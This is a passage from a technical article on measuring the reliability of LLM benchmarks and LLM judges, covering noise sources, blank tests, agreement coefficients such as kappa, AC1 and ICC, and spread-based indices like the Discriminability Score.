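| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |

The three judges missing from the last column were a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a duplicate of another judge that Anand reached through a different provider. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 on 30 MT-Bench items would take 25 judges drawn from a pool like the original nine, but only five from a pool like the remaining six. Anand concludes that a reliability figure is undetermined unless its author states which judges it is meant to cover. Even the last column is based on judges from only two companies, and the interval for MT-Bench runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so one current judge might be enough.

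The number of items needed grows very quickly near the limit. Anand also tested MT-Bench with its own judging instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers, which gave a limit of 0.798 for eight judges. Under these conditions, a single judge needs 77 items to reach a reliability of 0.75 and 209 to reach 0.78, but can't reach 0.80 with any number of items. Two judges reach 0.75 with 30 items.

The scoring method also mattered a great deal. On the same MT-Bench items with the same systems and judges, Anand's general-purpose 0–5 instructions gave a limit of only 0.623. When four judges chose between each system's response and a fixed model's response, the limit rose to 0.986. Judges apparently agree much more about which of two responses is better than about what score each deserves. That part of the study covered only 11 systems, some very weak by current standards, but the limit was still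 at least 0.95 without the oldest ones. However, systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their response came first, so each pair needs judging in both orders.

Anand also expressed the noise in points, as the smallest significant difference between two systems, which is 1.96 × √(2 × relative error variance). With the general-purpose instructions and one judge, this threshold was 0.63 points on 30 MT-Bench items and still 0.54 on all 80. All 17 MT-Bench improvements that Anand found in published papers were below the threshold, with a median of 0.17 points on the same scale. The improvements may be real, but because the threshold includes the noise from choosing a different judge, none of them was large enough for readers to be confident that another judge would confirm it.

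### Randomness in the models' responses

Many benchmarks need no judge because a program can check the answers. They still have noise from the choice of questions and from the models' own randomness. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. Their variances add up to the total:

total variance = variance of the expected score across questions + average variance of the score on one question

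Suppose model A always solves the same half of a large pool of questions and always fails the rest, while model B has a 50% chance of solving each question. On 100 questions drawn at random from the pool, both scores have a standard error of 5 points. Model A's error is all data noise, which comes from the draw of questions, so rerunning it on the same 100 questions gives exactly the same score. Model B's error is all prediction noise, which comes from randomness in its answers, so its score typically moves by several points on a rerun.

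Re-running a benchmark on the same questions therefore can't reveal data noise, however many times it is done. Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on repeated runs alone. Those intervals would be right if people cared only about those exact tasks, as with a driving test whose questions are public, but most benchmark users want to know about the wider ability.

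Wang estimates the noise between repeated runs by measuring the variation on each question and averaging it over the questions. This is more precise than computing each run's average score and measuring how much those averages vary, because five runs give only five averages. In a simulated benchmark of 100 questions and five runs, both methods were right on average, but the estimate from run averages had about 500 times the variance.

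Wang then measured the total noise in the difference between two models' scores for more than 100,000 pairs across many benchmarks. For models of similar ability that answer each question once, the standard error of the difference was usually close to the standard error of one model's score, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. If the models' results were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times as large. The smaller observed value implies a correlation of roughly 0.5 between two models' results on individual questions.

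In Wang's explanation, a model's success rates on different questions roughly follow a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, a U-shaped curve on which the model solves most questions nearly always or nearly never. For this curve, exactly half of the model's total variance of p(1 − p) is prediction noise. Prediction noise is independent between two models, so the two halves add up to p(1 − p) in the variance of the difference between their scores. Data noise adds little to that variance, because the same questions tend to be hard for models of similar ability.

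This also explains Wang's other main finding, that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise when two models face the same questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per model to each, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. The balance depends on the settings. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise dominated at a sampling temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. (Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word.)

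Averaging several answers to each question can therefore greatly reduce the difference needed for significance. For two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, Wang estimates that this difference is 11 points if the test ignores that both models faced the same problems. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers it to 8 points, and averaging over many answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

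The same applies to the design calculation above. Its model-by-item component of 60 could consist of 20 for lasting differences in what the models are good at and 40 for randomness in their responses. With 100 items and five responses to each, the error from this component would fall from 0.60 to 20/100 + 40/500, or 0.28, without any new items. If all 60 came from lasting differences instead, the extra responses wouldn't reduce this error.

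Wang's data come only from benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong, so the rule may not hold for essays or other work that a judge has to score. The calculations also treat questions as independent, so they leave out the effect Miller found for grouped questions.

### Asking the same judge again

Ayyagari's LLM judge sometimes changed its verdict on identical input. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how often this happens with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as judges. Each of 29 tasks had two responses of similarly high quality. Each judge picked which of the two was better 50 times, and also scored each response 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

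On average, 13.6% of a judge's choices on a task went against its own majority choice. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but for each judge, eight of the 29 tasks were above 20%, and one reached 56%. Rates above 50% are possible because judges could also declare a tie. Two runs of the same judge disagree with each other more often than a single run disagrees with the majority choice. For example, if a judge picks A 80% of the time and B 20%, two of its verdicts differ 32% of the time.

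These flips may not be entirely random. Yagubyan varied the order of the two responses between trials, so a judge biased towards the first response would also flip its verdict when the order changed.

Yagubyan calculates that on a benchmark of 100 such tasks, about 14 verdicts per run would go against the judge's usual choice. The effect on a model's score would be smaller, because some of these flips help the model and others hurt it. If the flips are independent and there are no ties, the number of wins would typically vary by three or four at most. This could still reorder two close models, but the effect on the score shrinks as the benchmark gets longer, unlike the effect of a judge's lasting preference for one of them.

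When the judges scored responses one at a time, 44.7% of the variance was within questions, meaning that it came from the judge giving the same response different scores. These scores typically varied by about 0.6 points. The share is high partly because the responses were so alike, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The same judges would look more reliable on a mixture of good and bad responses. The remaining 55.3% is variance between questions, and not all of it is useful for a leaderboard, because a benchmark is meant to measure differences between models.

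Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the flips to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Taking the majority of several verdicts also helped. A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 about 87% of the time, and it took 11 verdicts to reach 95%. But even 50 verdicts only establish the verdict of one judge on one prompt. The two judges' majority choices differed on seven of the 29 tasks, and a reworded prompt changed the majority choice in five of 20 cases. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* likewise notes that the consistency it found between runs generalizes only to the one prompt and model involved.

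The study is small, and both judges are older models from one company. Its percentages are a poor estimate of how often current judges' verdicts flip, especially since Yagubyan chose closely matched responses to make flips more likely. But the study does show that instability can be concentrated in a minority of tasks, so a benchmark could save money by repeating only the verdicts that turn out to be unstable.

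Each repeated run also has to produce a new response. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the judges initially returned a stored copy of the earlier answer in 99.8% of cases. The judges' randomness appeared to be zero until Anand noticed that the responses had the same identifiers.

### Prompt wording

The instructions to the model or the judge could be phrased in many ways. If all the models receive the same instructions, a phrasing that makes the task harder for all of them doesn't affect the ranking, but one that suits some models better than others does.

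*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compares prompt wording with other sources of noise. Three LLM judges decided whether 141 responses to hazardous requests were safe. Each judged every response eight times for each combination of five versions of the instructions and three temperatures, which produced 50,760 verdicts. Disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for 43.9% of the variance, and prompt wording for about 4%. The share due to disagreement rose to 60.6% when the judges were three leading models, which suggests that a weak judge was not the cause.

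These percentages depend on the method. The judges called 94% of the responses safe, so nearly all the variation comes from a few borderline cases. On a log-odds scale, disagreement between judges accounted for 87% of the variance instead of 44%, although the order of the sources stayed the same. Messing also warns that the 4% for prompt wording is probably too low, because a language model wrote the versions as paraphrases of one another. People writing instructions independently would probably differ more.

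Even a small component can matter if the benchmark draws from it only once. On a set of 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Messing attributes 43.4% of the variance to the questions and 0.5% to the prompt. With 200 questions and one prompt, the questions contribute 43.4/200, or 0.22, to the error and the prompt contributes 0.5, if changing the prompt shifts the scores on all questions together. Using three prompts would then reduce the error more than doubling the number of questions would.

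Ignoring such components makes confidence intervals too narrow. Adding items worsens this because the interval shrinks while the noise from the prompt and the judge stays the same. In the safety example, intervals based only on the variation between items contained the true value 80% of the time instead of the intended 95%, while Messing's full method reached 93%. These intervals are for the overall share of safe responses, so they concern absolute error. Rankings of models that share the same judges and prompts may be less affected.

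### Blank tests

Chemists check an instrument by running a blank, a sample that contains none of the substance they are looking for. Evaluators can check a benchmark in a similar way by entering the same model twice under different names, or by giving a judge two equivalent responses. The true difference is zero, so any difference in the results must come from noise or bias.

To check a whole leaderboard, one could have four raters score five copies of a single model, using the same layout as the five-model table. F should then exceed 3.26 only about 5% of the time. If F exceeds it much more often than that, an assumption behind the F-test is wrong. Each copy has to produce its own responses, or the check leaves out the model's randomness. Anand built such a check into the study of LLM judges by generating two extra sets of responses from twelve of the systems under identical settings.

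*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) reports blank tests on three judges with openly available weights: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. The title refers to the small current that flows through a light sensor in darkness. In the simplest test, the judge compared two empty responses, two that contained only spaces, or two identical texts, and could always declare a tie. Llama chose a winner in 67% of 120 comparisons, while the Qwen models never did.

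Usami and colleagues ran a harder test with 60 pairs of responses that covered the same required points in different words, showing each pair in both orders. A judge that picks the response in the same position both times is reacting to position, while one that picks the same response both times has a stable preference for something about the wording.

| Judge | Chose a winner (share of comparisons) | Same position both times (share of pairs) | Same response both times (share of pairs) |
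|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 97% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99% | 53% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26% | 8% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-14B passed the simple test perfectly but almost never declared a tie in the harder one. Empty and identical responses can expose a very poor judge, but passing that test is weak evidence of how a judge handles two good answers of equal quality, which are more common on a leaderboard. Judging each pair in both orders cancels most of Llama's errors, because each response wins once. It doesn't help with the 45% of pairs on which Qwen2.5-14B consistently preferred one wording, and repeating the judgment wouldn't either.

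Whether those stable preferences are errors depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Usami and colleagues defined quality as the number of required points a response covers, but a human reader might reasonably find one wording clearer than another. The responses were also artificial, and the three judges are small by current standards.

A judge that always declares a tie would pass every blank test, so the judge must also be tested on whether it detects real differences. When one response covered a single extra point, Qwen2.5-32B correctly preferred it 94% of the time. Usami and colleagues then told the judge more firmly to declare a tie if responses differed only in wording or style. Its false preferences disappeared, but it now preferred the response with one extra point only 50% of the time and otherwise declared a tie. With five extra points, it still chose correctly every time.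 The stricter instructions raised the size of the difference the judge needed before it named a winner, but did not make it better at detecting small differences.

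## Agreement coefficients

Studies that check an LLM judge against people usually report an agreement coefficient and rarely a separation ratio. An agreement coefficient measures how far raters give the same scores or labels, and dozens of them exist. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) cites a comparison in which 20 coefficients gave significantly different results on the same data. Krippendorff's alpha dominates in communication research, and Cohen's kappa dominates in most other fields.

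The choice of coefficient matters less than what the raters are agreeing about. Most published coefficients measure agreement about single responses, whereas a leaderboard ranks models. Raters can agree very well about responses without learning anything about which model is better, and they can still rank the models correctly when they agree poorly about responses.

### Agreement on labels

Suppose two raters each label 100 responses as good or bad. Percent agreement is the share of responses they label the same way. They would agree on some responses even if neither read them. If each rater calls a random half of the responses good, they will agree on about 50. If each calls a random 90% good, they will agree on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

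Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, subtracts this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

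Plain kappa counts all disagreements equally, which wastes information when the labels have an order. Suppose two raters sort 100 responses into bad, fair and good, each using the labels 30, 40 and 30 times, and they agree on 80. Kappa is 0.70 whether the other 20 disagreements are all one step apart, such as fair against good, or all between bad and good. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight. With quadratic weights, a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement, so weighted kappa is 0.83 in the first case and 0.33 in the second.

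Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The expected disagreement is the average difference between two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool, regardless of who gave them or to which response. The researcher chooses how to measure a difference. For unordered labels, any mismatch counts as 1, and for numerical scores, researchers normally square the gap. As Stanford notes, alpha can be used with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it is useful when each rater has seen only some of the responses.

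Krippendorff's alpha can be zero either because raters assign values at random or because they cannot distinguish among the things they rate (*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability*, 2021). If all the responses are equally good, alpha will be close to zero even when the raters are careful.

### The same agreement, two values of kappa

In both sets of responses below, two raters agree on 90 out of 100.

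| | Both say good | Only rater 1 says good | Only rater 2 says good | Both say bad | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced set | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Skewed set | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

In the balanced set, each rater says "good" half the time, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.80. In the skewed set, each rater says "good" 90% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.44. Raters who almost always agree can therefore have a low kappa if one label is much more common than the other, which statisticians call the kappa paradox.

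The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as a remedy. It has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement differently. Gwet assumes that raters are certain about most responses and guess at random on the rest, and he takes an even mix of labels as a hint that they are guessing. If π is the average share of "good" labels, chance agreement is 2π(1 − π). This equals 0.50 in the balanced set but only 0.18 in the skewed one, so AC1 rises to (0.90 − 0.18)/0.82, or 0.88. With K labels, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the chance term as the sum of π(1 − π) over all labels, divided by K − 1. This term never exceeds 0.5.

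### The dispute over kappa and AC1

*Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, a chapter by Gwet, describes kappa as unstable and AC1 as resistant to the paradox. The best experimental support for this view is *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022), in which more than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers set the lengths, so they knew which judgments were right. They also designed the screens so that people would guess only between the two longest bars. When two people guessed the same bar, they were therefore as likely to be right as wrong, so the researchers doubled the number of shared wrong answers to get the amount of agreement due to chance.

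Zhao and colleagues resampled these ratings into 384 sessions of 100 paired judgments and compared each coefficient with the true reliability. Percent agreement explained 84% of the variance in true reliability, AC1 72%, and kappa and alpha 31%. When 99% of the items in a session had the same right answer, kappa averaged 0.04, while true reliability averaged 0.56. Percent agreement overestimated reliability by 13 points on average, so it was better at ranking the sessions than at measuring how reliable each one was.

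Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reject AC1 on mathematical grounds. They point out that its baseline for agreement, 2π(1 − π), is strange because it is the probability that two independent raters *disagree*. AC1 can also be high when raters agree as little as their label totals allow. Suppose both raters call 90 of 100 responses good but never call the same response bad. They agree on 80, the lowest number possible with so many "good" labels. Kappa is −0.11, while AC1 is 0.76, close to the value of about 0.78 it would have if both raters labelled at random at the same rates.

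The disagreement is partly over what reliability means. *Do not force agreement* (2016) defends the view that these coefficients indicate agreement between coders, while Krippendorff objected to defining reliability that way. AC1 and percent agreement are closer to measuring how often a second rater would give the same label, whereas kappa and alpha are closer to measuring whether the labels distinguish one response from another.

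Kappa is usually the more relevant of the two because a benchmark is meant to tell models apart. In the skewed set, rater 1 called ten responses bad and rater 2 agreed on only five of them. If models differ mainly in how often they produce a bad response, nearly all the useful information is in the 15 responses that at least one rater called bad, and the raters agree on only a third of those. Percent agreement and AC1 mostly reflect the 85 easy responses. The bar experiment probably understates how much easy responses can inflate agreement, because its participants had no reason to favour a common answer. An LLM judge may well favour one. On a safety test where 94% of verdicts are "safe", as in Messing's study, a judge that labels every response "safe" would seem to agree with almost every other rater.

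However, kappa is also less precise on skewed data. The standard error of the agreement rate is 0.03 in both sets. If we treat chance agreement as known, the standard error of kappa is this figure divided by 1 minus chance agreement, which is 0.06 for the balanced set and 0.17 for the skewed one. The 95% interval for the skewed set runs from about 0.12 to 0.77. Readers can check this imprecision if a study publishes the four counts, whichever coefficient it uses.

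Verbal grades add to the confusion. On a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, one from 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial and anything higher is almost perfect. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the limits were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Others later applied the scale to AC1, including Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote. On that scale, agreement in the skewed set is "moderate" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

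### Agreement on scores

The usual coefficient for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the things rated. Its versions differ in whether they count differences in strictness between raters as disagreement, and in whether they describe one rater or the average of several.

The consistency version ignores strictness. With the mean squares from the analysis of variance written as M for models, R for raters and E for the residual, k raters and n models, the formula for one rater is

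ICC(C,1) = (M − E) / (M + (k − 1)E)

The absolute-agreement version counts strictness as an error:

ICC(A,1) = (M − E) / (M + (k − 1)E + (k/n)(R − E))

For the average of all k raters, the denominators shrink to M for consistency and to M + (R − E)/n for absolute agreement. The five-model table has four raters, with M = 11.84, R = 0.833 and E = 0.307.

| | One rater | Average of four raters |
|---|---|---|
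| Consistency | 0.904 | 0.974 |
| Absolute agreement | 0.875 | 0.966 |

The consistency ICC for the average of four raters, 0.974, equals the reliability calculated from the separation ratio, because (M − E)/M = 1 − 1/F. Like F, it is high mainly because of model E.

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both the consistency ICC and the absolute-agreement ICC instead of choosing one in advance. If the two are nearly equal, the raters are about equally strict. If the consistency ICC is well above the absolute one, some raters are systematically harsher than others, which an F-test on the raters can confirm. In the five-model table the gap is small (0.904 for consistency, 0.875 for absolute agreement), and the F-test on the raters was not significant (F = 2.7).

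The choice between the one-rater column and the average column depends on how the benchmark will be scored. A team that validates four judges together but then uses only the cheapest one should report 0.90, or 0.875 if the level of the score matters, because 0.97 applies only to the average of all four.

The consistency ICC is also stricter than its name suggests, because it falls when raters' scores differ in spread. If the gaps between models are exactly twice as large in one rater's scores as in another's, both rank the models the same way and their Pearson correlation is 1, but their consistency ICC is only 0.80.

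### Responses or models

All these coefficients are computed from the scores that several raters give to a set of items. The items are models in the five-model table, but in most studies of LLM judges they are single responses, and much of the variance between responses has nothing to do with which model is better.

For example, two models answer the same 100 questions and each gives 60 good answers. Two raters label all 200 answers and never disagree, so kappa is 1. But both models score 60%, and adding equally good raters would not separate them on these questions. The raters agree on which answers are good, and answer quality can vary because some questions are harder than others or because each model has its own strengths.

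Poor agreement about single responses can likewise go with excellent agreement about models, because averaging removes noise. The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists developed to predict the effect of lengthening a test, shows by how much. If r is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of an average of K ratings is

reliability = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

Suppose only 20% of the variance in single ratings comes from differences between models, so r is 0.20. An average of 16 ratings per model then has a reliability of 0.80, and an average of 50 has 10/10.8, or 0.93. A leaderboard based on these averages would be quite dependable, even though a single rating would be almost useless for choosing between two models.

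Human preferences show the same pattern. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-4 and 58 human experts compare responses from six models. With ties included, GPT-4 and a human gave the same verdict on only 66% of comparisons, but the models' overall win rates under GPT-4 closely matched those under human raters. With ties excluded, agreement on single comparisons rose from 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for models with very different win rates. The overall agreement rate therefore depends on which models the researchers paired.

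Even after averaging, GPT-4 gave its own responses a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. Zheng and colleagues had too little data to conclude that the judges favored their own responses.

### When ratings are not independent

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that the errors in the ratings are independent. Liljequist and colleagues state the same assumption for the simplest ICC. Fifty ratings from a benchmark often share errors, and the effect on reliability can be large.

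Suppose the variance of a single rating is 100 squared points. Of this, 20 comes from the models, 40 from how well a model happens to respond to a particular item, 5 from one judge's lasting preference for certain models, and 35 from everything else. All the models face the same items and judges, so difficulty and strictness cancel. The single-rating reliability is 0.20 as before, but 50 ratings can be worth very different amounts:

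| How the 50 ratings of each model arise | Error variance of the average | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 responses, a different judge for each | 80/50 = 1.6 | 0.93 |
| 50 responses, all rated by one judge | 5 + 75/50 = 6.5 | 0.75 |
| One response, rated by 50 judges | 40 + 40/50 = 40.8 | 0.33 |

Only the design in the top row satisfies the formula. In the other two designs, adding more ratings can't average out the single judge's preferences or the random variation in the single response.

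Multiple LLM judges may not be independent either. If they come from one company, or all like long answers, they will err in the same direction, and the true reliability will lie between the top two rows. Stanford warns that high agreement between judges does not rule out bias, since two judges can share one. A shared bias raises the measured agreement.

Published studies differ in which unit they use. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compares four LLM judges with clinical experts on responses to 1,000 counselling conversations. It averages each model's scores over all the conversations before computing the ICCs, so its results describe agreement about models. It reports good reliability for guidance and informativeness, less precise estimates for empathy, and some unreliability for safety and relevance. The judges also gave systematically higher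 scores than the experts. Because of the averaging, each ICC rests on only nine sets of responses despite the 1,000 conversations, and the widest confidence interval spans 0.79 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, used single items instead. Twelve people and six LLMs rated 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Humans and LLMs agreed most on the 0–5 scale and least on 0–10. Over all 150 items, the LLMs were highly reliable as a panel, but they agreed much less with one another on the benchmarks of conversation and summary quality. Pooling probably hid this because the benchmarks measure such different things. If raters give mostly low scores to items from one benchmark and high scores to items from another, the difference between benchmarks counts as variance between items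 and raises the ICC. The pooled ICC can therefore be high partly because judges can tell toxic text from a good summary, which they don't need to do for a leaderboard.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The largest study of agreement between LLM judges and human labels so far is by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 judges from nine providers on three sets of paired responses:

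- MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons in which human experts preferred one response or called a tie
- JudgeBench, with 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness
- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of one chosen and one rejected response

The judges gave about 541,000 verdicts in 118 runs during March and April 2026. They ran at temperature 0. Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted built-in reasoning in the models that had it, so the results may not hold for judges that reason at length.

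On MT-Bench, exact match, the share of verdicts that equal the human label, was 34 to 41 points higher than Cohen's kappa for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge with the highest kappa, matched 84.9% of human labels but had a kappa of only 0.51. Norman and colleagues conclude that exact match greatly overstates how well judges discriminate.

Their explanation is that MT-Bench has a balanced mix of three labels, which they say raises chance agreement. Cohen's formula implies the opposite. If both raters use the labels in the same proportions, chance agreement is lowest when those proportions are equal, and for three labels it is one third. An exact match of 84.9% would then give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333)/0.667, or 0.77. Rearranging Cohen's formula gives the gap one should expect:

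agreement − kappa = (1 − agreement) × chance / (1 − chance)

The table applies this to the average exact match of the 21 judges, assuming that all labels in a benchmark are equally common.

| Benchmark | Average exact match | Expected gap | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (three labels) | 83.1% | 8.5 points | 38.6 points |
| JudgeBench (two labels) | 79.1% | 20.9 points | 23.7 points |
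| RewardBench (two labels) | 91.2% | 8.8 points | 10.2 points |

On JudgeBench and RewardBench, chance correction explains nearly the whole gap. The RewardBench result also directly contradicts the label-balance explanation. Norman and colleagues randomised which response came first in each pair, so the RewardBench labels are balanced too, but its gap is the smallest of the three.

Ties are the likely reason for the discrepancy on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues computed exact match only on comparisons where the human had a preference, but computed kappa on the full set of human labels, which adds ties, the hardest comparisons. With chance agreement at one third, Gemini's kappa of 0.51 corresponds to 67% agreement over all three labels. Including ties would explain the drop from 85% to 67%, and correcting for chance would explain the drop from 67% to a kappa of 0.51, each about half the gap.

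Zheng and colleagues' older results fit this closely. GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included, and 66% gives a kappa of 0.49. Human experts agreed with one another on 63% to 67% of the same kind of comparison when ties were included, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45 to 0.5. The 21 judges' kappas range from 0.38 to 0.51, so the best of them agree with a human about as well as another human would, and a much higher kappa on these labels may not be possible.

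Norman and colleagues are right that exact match needs correcting for chance agreement. With two equally common labels and no ties, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. But the correction on MT-Bench is less than half as large as their figures suggest.

### Repeatable and biased

Norman and colleagues also ran the same judges several times on the same pairs and in both orders. They measured test-retest reliability as Krippendorff's alpha between a judge's repeated runs. Two judges had a reliability above 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10: Qwen 3 8B (0.992 and 0.192) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.988 and 0.125). High reliability doesn't rule out position bias, because a judge that always picked the first response would give the same answers on every run.

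The size of the bias is less certain. Norman and colleagues define it as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for one position, so 0.192 should mean Qwen picked one position about 69% of the time. But they report that swapping the order changed Qwen's verdict on only 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs. If a judge declares no ties, that limits the share for one position to about 59%, and the bias to 0.095. Either the published values are about twice what the definition gives, or the calculation included ties, in which case the number measures something besides position bias. The flip rates support the same conclusion without this problem. On JudgeBench, Qwen's test-retest reliability was 0.979, but its verdict changed with the order on 37% of pairs.

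All 21 judges showed almost no preference for length, with correlations below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict. Norman and colleagues caution that this result comes from one set of instructions and one way of measuring length.

Judges' results on one benchmark were a poor guide to their results on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. The judges' kappas spanned 60.4 points on JudgeBench and 13.5 on MT-Bench, and Norman and colleagues infer that JudgeBench discriminates between judges 4.5 times as sharply. That comparison ignores noise, which is greater on JudgeBench because it has only 350 pairs. The standard error of a typical kappa is about 4 points on JudgeBench and 1.5 on MT-Bench, if the MT-Bench comparisons are independent. The range is then about 14 standard errors on JudgeBench and nine on MT-Bench, a much smaller advantage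 for JudgeBench. But the MT-Bench comparisons all come from 80 questions, so their true standard error is probably larger and JudgeBench's advantage somewhat greater than this.

For anyone planning to use an LLM judge, Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa or alpha alongside exact match, swapping the order of responses, repeating the test at least three times, and using at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. Their coefficients all measure agreement on single comparisons, so a team that wants to rank models should also check whether the judge and human raters rank them in the same order.

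### When several ratings are reasonable

Every coefficient in this section treats disagreement as error. That is reasonable if each response has one correct label, but whether a joke is toxic or an answer is helpful can depend on how a coder reads the instructions. Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues argue in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* that ambiguity in a text can lead coders to different but equally valid classifications. A low kappa may therefore reflect ambiguity in the material rather than coder error.

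Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied how rating indeterminacy affects the validation of LLM judges. They use the term for cases in which a single rater would consider more than one rating correct. Most studies still force the rater to pick one. Suppose a person and a judge both think that "toxic" and "not toxic" are defensible for 30 of 100 comments, and hold the same view on the other 70. If the person labels the doubtful comments "toxic" and the judge labels them "not toxic", they agree on only 70%, although they see every comment the same way. A judge with worse judgment could easily score higher if it labeled doubtful comments "toxic", as the person does.

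Guerdan and colleagues therefore compared forced choices with "response sets", in which raters mark every option they consider reasonable. They used 11 rating tasks and eight commercial LLMs. On a toxicity task, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best judge when measured against forced choices, and Mistral Small ranked seventh out of eight. Measured against the response sets, Mistral Small was best, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with those of human raters.

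They also prove that one can't in general recover the response sets from forced choices unless the instructions specify how to answer when several options seem right, for example by offering "maybe" for cases where both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. One limitation of the study is that a rater may mark two options out of carelessness rather than real ambiguity.

Ambiguous responses can also change which model scores better. Suppose 10% of model A's responses are clearly toxic and 5% are borderline, while model B has 8% clearly toxic and 12% borderline. A looks safer if raters count borderline responses as toxic (15% against 20%), but B looks safer if they don't (8% against 10%). Stricter instructions would make the raters agree and raise kappa in either case, but somebody still has to decide how to count borderline responses.

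## Indices built on the spread of scores

Separation ratios, variance components and agreement coefficients need data that many benchmarks never publish, such as several ratings of each response or repeated runs. Benchmarks usually publish a table with one final score per model. Several research groups have proposed indices that need little more than this table. These indices all measure how far apart the scores are, and differ mainly in what they compare the spread with.

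### The Discriminability Score

Qian and colleagues define the Discriminability Score of a benchmark as

DS = (standard deviation / mean) × √(share of model pairs more than 0.02 apart)

The standard deviation and mean are those of the models' scores, which run from 0 to 1. The first factor is the spread relative to the average score. The second lowers the index when many models are nearly tied, but by only 29% if half of all pairs are nearly tied.

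The five models rated earlier average 0.64 on this scale, with a standard deviation of 0.154. (The standard deviation divides by the number of models instead of one less, which reproduces the published values.) Nine of the ten pairs count as different; the exception is A and B, which are exactly 0.02 apart. The Discriminability Score is therefore 0.24 × √0.9, or 0.23. Five evenly spaced models with the same mean and variance would get 0.24, so the score, like F and the separation ratio, depends little on how the models are spaced.

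Qian and colleagues computed the score for 15 benchmarks, five each in mathematics, general reasoning, and knowledge and understanding. They tested 11 open-weight models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They consider a score above 0.4 good and one below 0.2 minimal, and advise benchmark developers to aim for at least 0.2.

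The index was 0.74 for AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, 0.16 for MATH-500, and 0.11 for ARC, a science test. The table also includes IFBench, a test of following instructions. The means, standard deviations and last column are calculated from the published scores of the 11 models.

| Benchmark | Lowest and highest score | Mean | Standard deviation | DS | DS computed from error rates |
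|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0–53% | 19.4 | 14.8 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| IFBench | 11–33% | 23.4 | 7.8 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
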